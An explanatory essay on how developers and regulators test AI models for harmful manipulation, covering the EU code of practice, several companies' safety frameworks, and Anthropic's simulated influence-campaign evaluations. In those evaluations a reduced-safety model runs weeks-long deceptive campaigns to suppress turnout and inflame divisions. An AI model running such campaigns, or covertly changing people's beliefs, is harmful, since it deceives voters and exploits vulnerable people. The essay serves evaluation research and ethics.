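Harm isn't always proportional to the number of people persuaded. Changing 1% of votes makes no difference to the result of a landslide but can decide a close election. Assigning a dollar value to a vote or a friendship is also hard, so any ranking of domains by harm depends partly on the values of whoever makes it. Even so, rough estimates of harm would help developers decide where to spend their money. They could compare models on many randomly chosen topics, with a few people per topic, and save the largest samples for the two or three domains where a one-point effect would do the most damage.

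### What developers and regulators test now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, particularly manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is voluntary and lets developers choose which subject areas to test. Akbulut and colleagues note that it defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as the AI Act does. That definition favours testing domains where many people could lose a lot, but before a model's release developers can observe its behaviour more reliably than the harm it will cause.

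Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King explained in March 2026 that the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google bases its tests on the studies of policy, finance and health. These studies cover the widest range of domains of any tests with human participants described here, but a small bet on an invented fund is much less serious than the harm the threshold concerns.

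OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. That version of the framework therefore had no persuasion threshold for testers to check a model against.

#### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with rules such as the EU code, according to the company's page on its voluntary commitments. Its best-known safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, doesn't include manipulation among the catastrophic risks.

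Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

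Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, with obstacles such as account bans. In one scenario, the model tried to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions within a country. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, which is in the Tier 2 range.

Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer clearly distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Other copies of Claude also played the targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs. The company's 2024 study supports this caution, since it found that models' ratings of an argument's persuasiveness didn't correlate well with its effect on people. Today's models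 may be better judges, but someone would have to check their ratings against results from human participants.

Some earlier models also ranked differently in the two scenarios. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 at reducing turnout (24.0 to 23.5) but lower at inflaming divisions (23.5 to 26.0). Each score is the median of only eight attempts, so this may be chance. If it isn't, which model is more capable can depend on the scenario, even when both scenarios are political.

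Both scenarios are political, although building relationships and exploiting trust are just as important in romance and investment scams. This test would not reveal whether a model is much better or much worse at befriending a lonely person than at running hundreds of fake accounts. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test. Its later system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again had a section on influence campaigns, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

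### Testing deeply held beliefs and vulnerable people

The most informative experiments would often be unacceptable. For example, researchers would have to let an AI system try to talk patients out of treatment to learn whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm to participants isn't defensible, so they used invented products and small sums of money. Afterwards they explained the deception in a video and a text, and quizzed participants to make sure they understood. Anthropic likewise ruled out studying persuasion "in the wild" by running AI disinformation campaigns, because of the danger to the public.

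A debriefing works best when the belief is new and somebody can identify the false claims behind it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants whom the AI had misled believed the theory less after the debriefing than they had at the start. It would be much harder to restore a person's religious faith, or their trust in a partner, by admitting that the arguments against it were dishonest. During the conversation, the person may have found their own reasons to doubt, which a correction can't remove.

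Researchers have some safer options, but each leaves something out:

- They can have the AI argue for a beneficial change, such as giving up a false belief about a medicine. This shows that the belief can move, but an AI system that is good at arguing for the truth may not be equally good at arguing for a falsehood.
- They can ask for consent to a specific attempt at manipulation. But participants who know what is coming may resist it more, as the British participants did when a card told them that the chatbot was designed to persuade them.
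- They can have the AI talk to simulated people and count its manipulative tactics. No one gets hurt, but the tactics may not work on real people.

Counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effects, because a model that makes more manipulative attempts than another isn't necessarily more successful. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it maligned other groups were more likely to. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics, and the AI may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

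Vulnerable people are the hardest group to test. Someone who is grieving, psychotic or deeply in debt may be far easier to manipulate than the average participant, and an ethics committee would have good reason to exclude them. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and that it misleads 20% of them but only 2% of everyone else. Vulnerable users would then make up about a third of the people it misled. An experiment that excluded them would find that the chatbot misled 2% of participants, and its data would not show that vulnerable people were missing.
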